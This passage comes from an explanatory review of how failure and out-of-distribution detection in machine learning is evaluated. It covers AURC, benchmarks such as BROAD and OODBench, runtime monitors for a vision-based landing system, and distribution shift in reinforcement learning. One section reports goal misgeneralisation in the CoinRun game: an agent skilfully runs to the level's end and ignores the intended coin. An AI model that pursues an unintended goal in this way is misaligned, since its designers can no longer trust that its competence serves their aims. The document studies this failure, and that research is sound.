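| 95% | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 90% | Right | 40% | 0% |
| 80% | Wrong | 60% | 33% |
| 70% | Right | 80% | 25% |
| 60% | Wrong | 100% | 40% |

The last column averages 19.7%, so AURC is about 0.197, and lower is better. Jaeger and colleagues join the points of the curve with straight lines, which gives 0.157 here. AUROC is the fraction of pairs of one right and one wrong prediction in which the right one has the higher confidence. This is true of five of the six pairs here, so AUROC is 0.83.

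Suppose a new training method leaves these confidences unchanged but makes the classifier get the fourth photograph wrong as well. Every right prediction now has higher confidence than every wrong one, so AUROC rises to a perfect 1, although the classifier has become worse. AURC correctly worsens, rising from 0.197 to 0.287. This difference matters in practice because many detection methods change how the classifier is trained.

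*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) criticizes AURC, arguing that risk, defined this way, is unsuitable for averaging over thresholds. The averaging has an odd effect on the five predictions, where a mistake at the top of the ranking counts at every level of coverage and adds 0.457 to the average, while a mistake at the bottom adds 0.04.

A variant called e-AURC subtracts the AURC that a perfect ranking of the same predictions would achieve. For the original five predictions, a perfect ranking would have an AURC of 0.13, so e-AURC is 0.067. For the worse classifier, e-AURC is zero because its ranking is already perfect. Jaeger and colleagues reject e-AURC because it removes the effect of the classifier's accuracy from the score. According to *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, it removes that effect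 only partly, since several studies found that e-AURC still depends on accuracy.

### Softmax confidence against newer methods

The maximum softmax score is the highest of a classifier's label scores after the softmax function scales them. Jaeger and colleagues used AURC to compare it with newer scores from misclassification detection, selective classification, uncertainty estimation and OOD detection.

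They trained classifiers on six image collections, including CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, a set of wildlife pictures and a set of medical images. They tested 12 scores with convolutional networks (an older design) and nine with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. One of the newer scores comes from ConfidNet, an extra network that learns to predict the probability the classifier gives to the right label. Another is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features (the numbers in a late layer of the network) lie from the average features of the nearest training class, allowing for how much the features normally vary.

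The tests used ordinary images, images with 15 types of corruption at five strengths, unseen subclasses and new classes. To create unseen subclasses from CIFAR-100, Jaeger and colleagues trained a classifier on broad classes and left one subclass of each out of training, such as one breed of dog. In the new-class tests, they counted every image from a new class as a failure. They removed the ordinary images that the classifier got wrong so that the result would depend on the new classes.

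The table gives AURC, multiplied by 1,000, for the vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100:

| Test data | Maximum softmax | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| Corrupted images | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| Unseen subclasses | 70.0 | 158 |
| Similar new classes, from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| New classes from Tiny-ImageNet | 255 | 222 |
| House numbers from SVHN | 456 | 470 |

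A value of 14.2 means that about 1.4% of accepted predictions were wrong, averaged over all thresholds. Only figures in the same row are comparable. The subclass test used a separately trained classifier, and the new-class figures are high for every method because so many of the images count as failures.

The Mahalanobis distance performed better on two of the three sets of new classes and worse everywhere else, with the largest gap on unseen subclasses. A plausible reason is that a dog of an unfamiliar breed has unusual features even when the classifier correctly labels it a dog. A detector based on distance would then reject many correct outputs along with the wrong ones.

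Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no method from the literature beat softmax across a realistic range of failure causes. Softmax was best or close to best on ordinary images and on every shift except new classes. This is good evidence against calling any of the tested scores a general failure detector, especially because the researchers checked their versions of the methods against the published results.

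However, "softmax" in this conclusion covers two scores. One is the plain maximum. The other averages the softmax outputs of 50 runs of the network, each with some units randomly switched off (Monte Carlo dropout). Someone who has to choose between them in advance can't be sure of picking the better one. With the transformer, the averaged version scored 304 on a shifted set of the medical images, and the plain version scored 62.5.

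Neither softmax score always performed best, even in tests without new classes. With convolutional networks on the medical images, ConfidNet scored 5.04 on ordinary test data and 132 on shifted data, compared with 6.93 and 143 for the better softmax score (lower is better).

The ConfidNet results also show that the choice between AUROC and AURC can change which method ranks first. ConfidNet's inventors reported a higher AUROC than the dropout average on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, which AURC rewards. The dropout average had the better (lower) AURC on ordinary images, at 5.23 against 5.32 on CIFAR-10 and 67.0 against 72.7 on CIFAR-100.

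Rounding error may have made softmax scores look worse in earlier work than they are. Programs usually store these scores with 32 bits. When a network is very confident, many of its scores round to exactly 1, so those predictions can't be ranked against each other. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64 bits improved the AURC of the softmax score from 3.48 to 0.95. In a comparison that uses 32 bits, a new method could therefore look better than softmax only because it avoids this rounding error.

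The study also compared measures of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The aleatoric measure generally did better on ordinary images, as the usual theory predicts, but the epistemic measure did not do better on shifted ones.

Even a good ranking doesn't determine where to put the threshold. In one experiment, Jaeger and colleagues used ConfidNet on CIFAR-100 and chose thresholds meant to keep the error rate among accepted predictions below 15%. Thresholds chosen on held-out ordinary images worked on other ordinary images but began to fail on corrupted ones.

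### Five kinds of shift in one benchmark

Jaeger and colleagues did not test attacks or images that show two classes. Guille-Escuret and colleagues included both in BROAD, a benchmark of twelve datasets for classifiers trained on ImageNet. It covers five kinds of shift:

- new classes (three datasets)
- attacks (two methods)
- synthetic images (two image generators)
- corruptions (blur, noise, snow and brightness, all at full strength)
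- photographs that show at least two ImageNet classes (one dataset).

They tested existing detectors on a vision transformer and on ResNet-50, a convolutional network. They avoided detectors that need examples of the shift in advance, or used default settings so that no examples were needed. The table gives AUROC, multiplied by 100, for the transformer. ViM combines an image's features with its label scores, and the ensemble is their own method.

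| Detector | New classes | Attacks | Synthetic images | Corruptions | Two classes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 90.6 | 58.5 | 64.8 | 78.6 | 71.9 | 72.9 |
| ViM | 95.8 | 56.9 | 61.0 | 79.8 | 68.5 | 72.4 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 97.4 | 74.8 | 69.0 | 83.3 | 63.4 | 77.6 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 89.2 | 85.6 | 72.5 | 95.6 | 26.1 | 73.8 |
| Ensemble | 95.0 | 82.7 | 78.5 | 92.8 | 73.3 | 84.4 |

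ViM is excellent on new classes but close to chance on attacks. The all-layer Mahalanobis score is the best in the table on corruptions, but its 26.1 on images with two classes means that these images usually scored as more normal than ordinary photographs. Reversing the score would raise the 26.1 to 73.9 but lower its 95.6 on corruptions to 4.4.

Within these averages, the AUROC of the softmax score was only 26.6 when the attacker used projected gradient descent to compute the alterations against the transformer itself. The attacked images therefore tended to get higher confidence than the unaltered ones. An alarm triggered by low confidence would tend to flag unaltered images more often than attacked ones, even though the attack had reduced the transformer's accuracy to less than 1%.

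A detector's ranking also depends on the network. Among existing detectors, the last-layer Mahalanobis score had the best average on the transformer but the third worst on ResNet-50.

#### Detecting the shift or detecting the error

All of these figures measure whether a detector recognises the shift, even on images the classifier labels correctly. ResNet-50 correctly labelled 88.6% of the images from one generator, compared with 74.2% of real photographs. Someone who wants to catch fake photographs needs a detector that flags these images, but someone who only wants correct labels would lose many correct answers by rejecting them.

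Guille-Escuret and colleagues therefore ran a second test for attacks and corruptions, in which detectors had to separate altered images that the classifier got wrong from original images that it got right. The detectors ranked in much the same order as before. The researchers suggest that a detector may not have to sacrifice detecting shifts to detect the errors they cause, or the reverse.

That conclusion seems too optimistic, because this test leaves out altered images that the classifier still labels correctly. A detector can therefore reject every altered image without penalty. But the transformer labelled 76% of the brightened images correctly, so rejecting them all would discard mostly correct answers.

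Their results on ordinary ImageNet photographs also suggest a trade-off between detecting corruption and detecting mistakes on ordinary images. Softmax separated the transformer's right and wrong outputs on these photographs with an AUROC of 89.2, compared with 75.7 for ViM. The all-layer Mahalanobis score, which was so good at detecting corruption, had an AUROC of 54.9, where chance is 50, so it would give little warning when the transformer misclassifies an ordinary photograph of a dog.

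#### The ensemble and its limits

Since different detectors fail on different shifts, Guille-Escuret and colleagues combined them. They computed several detection scores for each of 45,000 held-out ordinary images, kept the images that the classifier labelled correctly, and fitted a mixture of ten Gaussians to their scores. Their method flags a new image if its combination of scores is improbable under this mixture. This can catch images whose individual scores are unremarkable, such as one that the classifier labels with high confidence even though its features are fairly far from the training features, if ordinary images rarely combine the two.

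On the transformer, the ensemble averages 84.4, which is 6.9 points above the best existing detector. On ResNet-50 it averages 73.9, only about two points above the best existing detector, SHE, at 71.9. Guille-Escuret and colleagues report an improvement of 4.04 points on ResNet-50, but they measure it against ReAct, which has a lower average than SHE in their own table.

The ensemble rarely has the best score on any single shift, but it has the best average because none of its results is as bad as the Mahalanobis score's 26.1. On the transformer's ordinary errors, the three versions of the ensemble scored between 82.6 and 85.8, while plain softmax scored 89.2. Someone whose classifier mostly fails on ordinary photographs would do better with softmax alone.

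Running time is another limit, since the slowest version takes up to 14 times as long as the classifier alone. A faster version adds only 19% to 25% to the classifier's running time and was nearly as good at recognising shifts on average.

BROAD also includes no attacks designed with knowledge of the detector, so the ensemble's score of 82.7 on attacks is for attacks that targeted only a classifier. Guille-Escuret and colleagues cite earlier work by Carlini and Wagner, who defeated ten detectors by designing attacks against them.

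### Background and meaning in text

The same split between detectors appears with text. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) compared two detectors on 14 pairs of English datasets and explained in advance where each should fail.

They divide the features of a text into semantic features s, which help to predict the label, and background features b, which do not. In a film review, "best" is semantic and "movie" is background if the label is "positive" or "negative". If the two kinds of feature are independent and b has the same distribution for every label, then

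P(Y | s, b) ∝ P(s | Y) P(Y).

A classifier that has learned the right probabilities gives the same confidence to a book review as to a film review with the same words of praise, so its softmax score cannot reveal that the background, here the subject of the review, has changed. A density model estimates how probable the whole text is, so its score depends on both background and meaning. But the background may affect the score so much that the model fails to detect a change of meaning.

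To test this, they used the softmax score of RoBERTa, a language model they trained further as a classifier. Their density model was GPT-2, a network of similar size trained further on the same texts. They scored each text by its perplexity under GPT-2, which is high if the model predicts the next word badly. The table shows AUROC, multiplied by 100, for five of the 14 pairs. Each example in SNLI, MNLI and RTE has two sentences, and the classifier decides whether one follows from the other.

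| Training data | Other data | Main change | Perplexity | Softmax | Accuracy on training source, then on other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five news topics | 36 other news topics | New classes | 60.2 | 78.9 | – |
| Four Wikipedia categories | Ten other categories | New classes | 75.4 | 88.8 | – |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Reviews of businesses (Yelp) | Background | 98.7 | 57.5 | 93.8%, 94.4% |
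| SNLI | RTE | Background | 94.6 | 78.7 | 90.1%, 67.5% |
| MNLI | RTE | Background | 68.0 | 76.5 | 84.8%, 76.5% |

Softmax did better on both pairs with new classes, and perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 pairs with a changed background, all except MNLI against RTE. Two pairs are weak evidence that softmax is generally better on new classes, but the evidence for perplexity on background changes is stronger.

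The film-review classifier was slightly more accurate on Yelp reviews than on film reviews, so its confidence on Yelp was justified. In a paper on OOD detection, the result would still look like a failure of softmax. Perplexity detected the change from film reviews to Yelp almost perfectly, although the change did not reduce accuracy. Arora and colleagues suggest that for such changes, it may be better to help the classifier adapt than to flag the inputs.

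Both detectors generally failed on challenge data, which researchers write to expose a model's weaknesses. Softmax failed when the classifier relied on a misleading cue and gave a wrong answer with high confidence. Perplexity was slightly more robust, but it failed on repeated words because repetition is easy for a language model to predict. The equation also does not apply if the classifier has learned to rely on the background, as with the dog on the sofa.

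### Do classifier-based detectors measure the wrong thing?

Li and colleagues argue that these inconsistent results have a more fundamental cause than narrow benchmarks. OOD detection is meant to determine whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Feature-based detectors measure how far an input's features are from the training features, and detectors based on label scores measure how uncertain the classifier is about which known label to choose. Neither measurement establishes whether the distribution is different, and Li and colleagues think that no adjustment of the scores can fix this.

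Their simplest demonstration uses a network trained on three classes of CIFAR-10 (airplanes, cats and trucks), which it classified with about 95% accuracy. Images of dogs produced features that overlapped almost completely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537. The network's training had never required it to tell cats from dogs, so it had not learned the features that separate them.

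Li and colleagues then estimated how much of this problem any detector based on features could avoid. They trained a linear classifier to separate the features of ordinary images from those of OOD images, whereas a real detector could not be trained on the OOD images it will meet. The classifier still made errors on difficult new classes. The error was more than 5% even for the largest network they tested, which was trained on a huge collection of internet images. They call this error irreducible, but the test sets a limit only for linear classifiers, since a more flexible one might separate the same features better.

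Another part of the error came from irrelevant features. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space improved the Mahalanobis distance method by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that worked best for one OOD dataset worsened results on others, so choosing them requires knowing what kind of OOD input to expect.

Li and colleagues tested detectors that use label scores, setting the threshold so that each detector accepted 95% of ordinary ImageNet images. At that threshold, the detectors also accepted more than 60% of OOD images, averaged over 14 networks and several datasets. They also did poorly at distinguishing ordinary ImageNet photographs that show several classes from images of new classes, with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

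In BROAD, Guille-Escuret and colleagues would count a detector as correct if it flagged an image like the cat beside a dog, whereas Li and colleagues would count that as a mistake.

#### Proposed remedies

Li and colleagues also tested several common remedies:

- **Training on outliers.** Engineers can train a classifier to be unsure about a collection of unrelated images. This improved the detection of most new classes, but accuracy on changed images of known classes fell by more than 10%.
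- **An extra label for "anything else".** With keyboards and porcupines as the known classes and cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else", a network recognised bottles and cans as unknown. It did badly on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines.
- **Epistemic uncertainty.** More training data reduces uncertainty about the right model, so the signal that should reveal OOD inputs fades. In their experiment, detection became worse as the training set grew.
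- **Combining features and label scores.** This helped for some networks and datasets but not consistently, because both fail when the features of known and unknown classes overlap.
- **Larger models and more data.** These usually helped, but only slowly on new classes that resemble the known ones.

#### Replies to the argument

The argument is a convincing criticism of detectors presented as tests of where an input came from. It is weaker when the aim is to catch wrong outputs, because uncertainty about the label is then much closer to what the detector should measure. This fits the good results for softmax in the study by Jaeger and colleagues. However, label uncertainty does not flag the fox if the classifier confidently calls it a dog.

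An experiment by Li and colleagues shows why the aim matters. They trained a language model on MNLI and found that detectors based on its label scores accepted more than 95% of examples from SNLI, which they count as a failure. But the two datasets share the same task and labels, and the MNLI classifier of Arora and colleagues was right on 80.4% of SNLI, compared with 84.8% of MNLI. Although that classifier was a different network, its accuracy suggests that accepting most of the SNLI examples was reasonable.

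A detector can also be useful without measuring exactly what its designers want. In BROAD, several detectors reached an AUROC above 95 on new classes when used with the transformer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these methods sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks and that training on many classes generally helps, but their examples show that the methods can still fail on some new classes.

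Li and colleagues recommend methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, this requires an assumption about what the other distribution looks like. Zhang and Wischik's likelihood ratio has the same difficulty. Examples labeled "anything else" can supply that assumption, and Li and colleagues accept that this can work if the examples represent what the system will encounter. They consider that unrealistic for self-driving cars, which keep encountering new kinds of unexpected input. It may be realistic for a cat door whose owner knows that foxes live nearby.

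More recent work has begun to treat detecting errors and detecting new classes as parts of one problem. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) describes the two as complementary and introduces SURE+, a classifier that combines techniques from both fields. This makes sense given the finding that softmax works well on ordinary errors while other scores do better on some new classes. Attacks would still need separate tests, because neither field normally includes them.

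## What do the terms mean for robots, reinforcement learning and large pretrained models?

"Out-of-distribution" is always relative to some reference. For the cat-or-dog classifier, the obvious reference is its training photographs, but the choice is harder for other systems. Safety engineers compare a robot's surroundings with the conditions they designed it for, regardless of which images its software learned from. A reinforcement learning program partly creates its own data by acting. The training data of the largest pretrained models are so vast, and often secret, that few people could check whether an input resembles them.

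### The conditions a system is designed for

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is supposed to work, such as certain roads, weather and times of day. The idea comes from self-driving cars, and EASA, the European aviation safety agency, has adopted it for machine learning in aircraft. An ODD specifies conditions without giving their densities or probabilities, so it can include heavy rain even if heavy rain almost never falls.

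Hodge and colleagues compare the ODD with what a model has learned, using the example of a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's ODD. A rare European sign is inside it, but the model may not have learned that sign because few training images show it. The model may also have failed to learn another European sign, despite having enough data, because of the training settings the engineers chose. More images should help with the rare sign, and different training settings should help with the other. The manufacturer needs to do neither for the Chinese sign unless it decides to sell the car in China.

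In their diagram, everything the model has learned lies inside the ODD, but in practice training sets can extend beyond it. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) found that only 7,868 of 12,212 synthetic training images of runways, or about 64%, were within the range of positions and angles specified for a landing aircraft. An image taken from too far to one side could therefore look just like the training data and still be outside the ODD.

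The mismatch can go both ways at the cat door too. Suppose its specification says "one animal at a time, in daylight":

| | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| **Like the training photographs** | An ordinary dog (7) in daylight | A cat beside a dog (5), since a few training photographs show both |
| **Unlike the training photographs** | A dog of an unfamiliar breed (2) in daylight | The same dog in an infrared photograph at night |

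Hodge and colleagues use "OOD" for both comparisons. They describe OOD detection as noticing when a system leaves its ODD, but they also call the two unlearned European signs OOD "with respect to" the model. In the second usage, a sign can be OOD even if the training set contains many pictures of it.

### Should a monitor look for unfamiliar inputs or for errors?

A runtime monitor is a component that rejects a model's outputs during use if they seem unsafe. Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers should judge monitors by whether they catch the model's errors, a task they call out-of-model-scope (OMS) detection. In their view, OOD detection is only a substitute for this task, based on the assumption that a network gives correct outputs for inputs like its training data. Researchers with labelled test data don't need the substitute, because they can easily run the network and count its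 errors.

*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts this approach. It defines a good monitor as one that rejects incorrect predictions and accepts correct ones, whether or not the inputs are OOD.

The approach also changes how engineers should build a monitor. Most monitors learn what is "normal" from the network's training set, which usually includes some examples that the network gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues recommend removing those examples first, and report that this produces better monitors. If a network misclassifies a picture of a dog, its internal features for that picture probably don't resemble those for other dogs, so it makes little sense to treat them as normal.

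They call the OMS setting unambiguous, which is only partly true. Counting errors requires knowing the right answers, and they ask whether a heavily brightened picture of a dog is still a dog. If that is unclear, then it is unclear both whether the picture is OOD and whether the output "dog" is an error. The results also depend on which test images are chosen, since a monitor that catches most errors on blurred pets may catch few on foxes. Still, the argument seems right about what to measure. It doesn't establish what information a monitor should use, because the right answer isn't available when the monitor is in use.

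### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues, who include Guérin and two of his earlier co-authors, keep all three reference points and give each its own monitor:

| Monitor | What it looks for | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | Conditions outside the specification | Sensor readings, and sometimes the input |
| OOD | Inputs inside the ODD but unlike the training data | The input and facts about it, but nothing from the model |
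| OMS | Signs that the model is making an error | The model's internal features or its output |

This scheme reclassifies most existing "OOD detectors". The softmax score and the Mahalanobis distance both use numbers that the model computes, so they become OMS monitors. An odd internal feature could come from an odd input or from the model misreading an ordinary one, and the feature alone doesn't show which. In the earlier paper by Guérin and colleagues, OOD and OMS were two ways to evaluate the same monitor, while in this scheme they are also two ways to design one.

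The scheme also counts adversarial attacks as a source of in-distribution errors, so the OMS monitor would have to detect the altered cat (6).

Another 2026 paper about landing aircraft, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, uses the terms differently. It starts from EASA guidance that lists three things to monitor: the input, the output and the model's representation of the situation. It places the ODD under input monitoring and OOD detection, including checks on whether several models agree, under output monitoring. Dario and colleagues would call these agreement checks OMS monitoring because they examine outputs. An engineer who read both papers could therefore take "OOD monitor" to mean a tool that doesn't examine the model at all or one that examines only the model.

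#### What the monitors caught

To try out the scheme, Dario and colleagues trained a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, to draw a box around the runway in an image. They used only the training images inside the ODD, and kept images of the same runway out of both the training and validation sets at once, because such images are too similar. They then added three simple monitors:

- The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and angles against the permitted range. It could not check the weather, because the dataset has no information about it.
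- The OOD monitor measured brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. It flagged an image if any of the four was extreme compared with the training images.
- The OMS monitor compared the detector's internal features for each predicted box with those it had produced for correct boxes in training.

The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways. An image counted as wrong if the detector missed the runway, drew a box where there was no runway, or placed the box too inaccurately. The table gives percentages of all test images, except in the last column, which is calculated from the others.

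| Monitor | Wrong and rejected | Wrong but accepted | Right but rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
| OMS | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors caught 48% of the errors, but they also rejected 40.8% of all images (last column). Rejecting that many at random would have caught 40.8% of the errors. Dario and colleagues conclude from this catch rate, and from the fact that the monitors' separate gains nearly add up, that the monitors complement each other. But gains from random rejection would nearly add up as well. The OMS monitor alone left almost the same error rate among accepted images while rejecting only a quarter as many images.

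This complaint is fair for the OOD monitor but less so for the ODD monitor. Nobody has promised that the system works outside its ODD, so a pilot may want images from outside it rejected even if the detector is right about them.

In a second test, Dario and colleagues corrupted the same images in five ways at three strengths. The ODD monitor cannot notice this, because the aircraft's recorded position doesn't change. Four of the fifteen results, again as percentages of all images:

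| Corruption | Detector wrong | OOD monitor: wrong rejected | OOD monitor: right rejected | OMS monitor: wrong rejected | OMS monitor: right rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest fog | 29.3 | 28.1 | 66.6 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6 | 6.0 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 10.8 |
| Weakest noise | 31.9 | 31.9 | 67.9 | 3.9 | 11.4 |
| Strongest noise | 81.6 | 81.6 | 18.4 | 4.7 | 8.5 |

The OOD monitor caught every error under the strongest noise because it rejected every image. It also rejected nearly every image under the weakest noise, although the detector was still right about two-thirds of them. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such corruptions are rare. That may be true of noise from a faulty camera, but fog is not rare at airports.

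Under the strongest noise, the detector was wrong on about 82% of all images but on only about 36% of the images the OMS monitor rejected, so rejecting images at random would have worked better. One likely reason is that the monitor examines only the boxes the detector draws. If noise makes the detector miss the runway altogether, there may be no box to examine.

Dario and colleagues accept that the monitors reject too many good images for use in a safety-critical system. They also chose simple methods, so the results don't show how well a better monitor of each kind could work.

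### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by acting. At each step it observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to raise the total reward. The agent's choices affect what it sees next. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that starts going under the bed will collect new kinds of images even if the room has not changed.

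This makes it easy to mistake a change in behaviour for a change in the world. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers compare several different things under the name "distributional shift". One common definition compares whole trajectories, which are sequences of states s and actions a. For trajectories with the same starting conditions, it multiplies two ratios at every step:

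(q(s′|s, a) / p(s′|s, a)) × (π_c(a|s) / π(a|s)).

The first ratio compares a learned world model's prediction of the next state s′ (q) with the real environment's behavior (p). The second compares two policies. Because the ratios are multiplied across steps, small differences grow quickly. If the two ratios multiply to 1.1 at every step, the total product is about 117 after 50 steps. This would count as a large shift under the definition, even though the model might be only slightly inaccurate and the environment unchanged.

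Wibowo and colleagues prefer to ask which part of the process changed. They start from the joint distribution of everything that happens in one step, where o is the observation and r the reward. For the first step, one can write it as

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) p(o|s) π(a|o) p(s′|s, a) p(r|s, a, s′).

Each factor is a possible source of shift. The examples below are invented:

| Factor | Component | Change for a robot vacuum cleaner |
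|---|---|---|
| p(s) | Initial states | The owner moves the charging station to another room |
| p(o\|s) | Observations | Dust covers the camera |
| π(a\|o) | Policy implementation | The robot runs a compressed copy of its policy, which sometimes picks other actions |
| p(s′\|s, a) | Dynamics | A thick carpet slows the wheels |
| p(r\|s, a, s′) | Rewards | The owner starts to mind noise as well as dirt |

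In the third row, Wibowo and colleagues count only a change in the mechanism that turns the policy into actions as a shift in the policy's implementation. They don't count the changes that training constantly makes to the policy itself.

They then ask when the change happened. If the owner lays the carpet before the robot arrives, the robot faces a difference between training and deployment, and they call this problem OOD generalisation. If the owner lays it while the robot is in use and still learning, the problem is non-stationary adaptation. The same robot can face both. "OOD" therefore describes when the change happened, and a reader who wants to know what a robot has been tested for must also be told what changed, such as the carpet, the camera or the reward.

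The distinction matters because an algorithm that copes well with a change in one component may not cope well with a change in another. Wibowo and colleagues compared three standard learning algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO, in Gridworlds, which are small artificial worlds made of squares. They measured how far performance fell immediately after a change, and then how quickly and how fully it recovered. The ranking of the algorithms depended on which component had changed, and none was best throughout. Results from small grids are weak evidence about real robots, but Wibowo and colleagues found the same pattern in the published benchmarks they examined.

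They also report that none of the studies they selected for review tested a change in observations or in policy implementation. This may partly reflect how they selected the studies, since they also discuss Robust-Gymnasium, a benchmark that disturbs both observations and executed actions.

Their method works when an experimenter has made the change and knows what it was. Inferring the cause from a robot's data alone is still an open problem, as it is for the batch of unlabelled pet photographs. If the vacuum cleaner starts missing spots, its log might be equally consistent with a dirty lens and a thick carpet.

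#### When a capable agent pursues the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralisation is a failure in which an agent stays competent after a shift in conditions but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) studied it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When they put it elsewhere, the agent still ran skilfully to the end and often went past the coin. Getting the coin and going to the end had earned the same reward, so nothing in the training data favoured the intended goal. This is another example of underspecification, like the classifiers that relied on ears or on fur.

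In the scheme of Wibowo and colleagues, moving the coin changes the initial states, because the coin's position is part of how a level begins. It does not change the rewards, because touching the coin still earns the same amount. Someone who watched only the agent might well conclude that the rewards had changed instead.

The total reward doesn't reveal this kind of failure either. Suppose two agents each play 100 levels in which the coin is in an unusual place (the figures are invented):

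| | Collects the coin | Reaches the end |
|---|---|---|
| Clumsy agent | 30 levels | 35 levels |
| Skilful agent with the wrong goal | 30 levels | 95 levels |

Both agents earn the same reward. More practice at jumping would help the first, but it might only make the second better at running past coins. A detector that flags the coin's unusual position would give the same warning for both. An experimenter who wants to tell them apart has to guess what the wrong goal might be and measure progress towards it, which is much easier in a game with one coin than in a household.

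### Models with vast or secret training data

For large pretrained models, one solution is to choose a smaller reference point than the original training data. Arora and colleagues use the dataset from the last round of training, such as a set of film reviews, and Miyai and colleagues use the list of classes a user types in. Neither choice requires knowing what was in the original training data.

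*OODBench*, a 2026 benchmark for models that process images and text, tries to make a claim about the training data. It repeats the usual condition that semantic shift means new labels, but doesn't base its tests on this because nobody can list every category that such a model has encountered. Its images show ordinary things such as people, cars and animals. An object counts as OOD if it appears in an unusual form or has little to do with the image's main subject, as would probably be true of a cup at the edge of a street scene.

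OODBench used two existing models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to find such objects automatically. Both models score how well a caption fits an image. An object was flagged if the score for its correct name was below 0.05 or if another name scored higher. Objects that both models flagged went into a "hard" set, and those that only one flagged went into a "simple" set. People then checked samples. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions of the form "Does this image contain a cup?", half of them negated so that a model can't score well by always answering "yes".

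The team looked for further evidence because two models' scores don't show what other models were trained on. Their argument about a model depends on whether its training data are public or secret.

#### Open models: was the object ever named?

The team found 50 models with public training data that included COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. They applied the same rules to COCO's training images to flag objects. For each model, they searched all the text that accompanied those images in training, such as captions and conversations, and counted how often it named the flagged object. A model passed if this rate was at most 5%, allowing for statistical uncertainty.

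Of the 50 models, 49 passed, from which the team infers with 95% confidence that at least 89% of comparable models would pass. With a limit of 2% instead of 5%, only 27 passed, and the lower bound falls to 39%. In a further test, the flagged objects in the benchmark's COCO images were distributed much like those in the training images.

The confidence figures treat the 50 models as independent, but 13 of them are different sizes of InternVL2 and InternVL2.5, and models in one family usually share most of their training data. A more serious problem is that a low overlap doesn't show that a model's training data lacked a kind of object. Captions rarely mention a cup at the edge of a street scene, so the overlap will be low even if the training text describes thousands of other cups.

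These images would be in-distribution by the usual convention, because the models had trained on COCO's training images and the benchmark takes its COCO images from COCO's official validation set. Under the label rule of Yang and colleagues, a cup is not OOD either, since "cup" is a familiar word. The images therefore count as OOD only if an unmentioned object is treated as outside the distribution.

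#### Closed models: does performance fall?

Nobody outside OpenAI and Google can search the training data of GPT-4o and Gemini, so for these models the team used performance. The table gives accuracy on the questions, where guessing would score 50%:

| Model | Comparison data | Simple set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |

The drop is too large to be chance, since none of 2,000 random reshufflings of the labels "in-distribution" and "OOD" produced one as large. The team also argues that the drop resembles that of open models, which had already passed the overlap test, and concludes that the closed models treat the data as OOD too.

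The resemblance is fairly loose. It is based on only two open models, InternVL2-8B and InternVL2.5-8B, and the variation in their results set the tolerance at 7.0 percentage points. GPT-4o lost 4.7 to 6.1 points more accuracy than those models did on average, so its loss counted as equivalent.

There are now four ways to define OOD for a pretrained model, and they differ in whether a model could do well on OOD data:

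| An input or dataset is OOD if | What one has to know | Could a model do well on it? |
|---|---|---|
| It differs from the data of the last round of training (Arora and colleagues) | That dataset | Yes |
| It belongs to no class on the user's list (Miyai and colleagues) | The list | Only by rejecting every class |
| The training text did not name the object in the image (OODBench, open models) | All the training text | Yes |
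| The model does worse on it than on comparison data (OODBench, closed models) | The right answers | No, because it would then not be OOD |

### Is it circular to say that models fail on OOD data?

If data count as OOD for GPT-4o because its performance falls on them, then "GPT-4o does worse on OOD data" is true by definition. Guérin and colleagues mention a similar definition, in which a set of images is OOD if a model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen limit. They consider this definition unambiguous, but point out that it makes OOD depend on the model and apply to a set of images instead of a single image. The definition is useful for monitoring a drop in performance, but not for explaining one.

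The images were selected using CLIP and BLIP-2, not GPT-4o, so GPT-4o could have answered every question correctly. The result is therefore informative, because it shows that objects which two older models fail to recognise are also hard for newer ones. The reasoning becomes circular only if someone adds that the images are hard because they lie outside GPT-4o's training distribution, since the only evidence for this is that they are hard.

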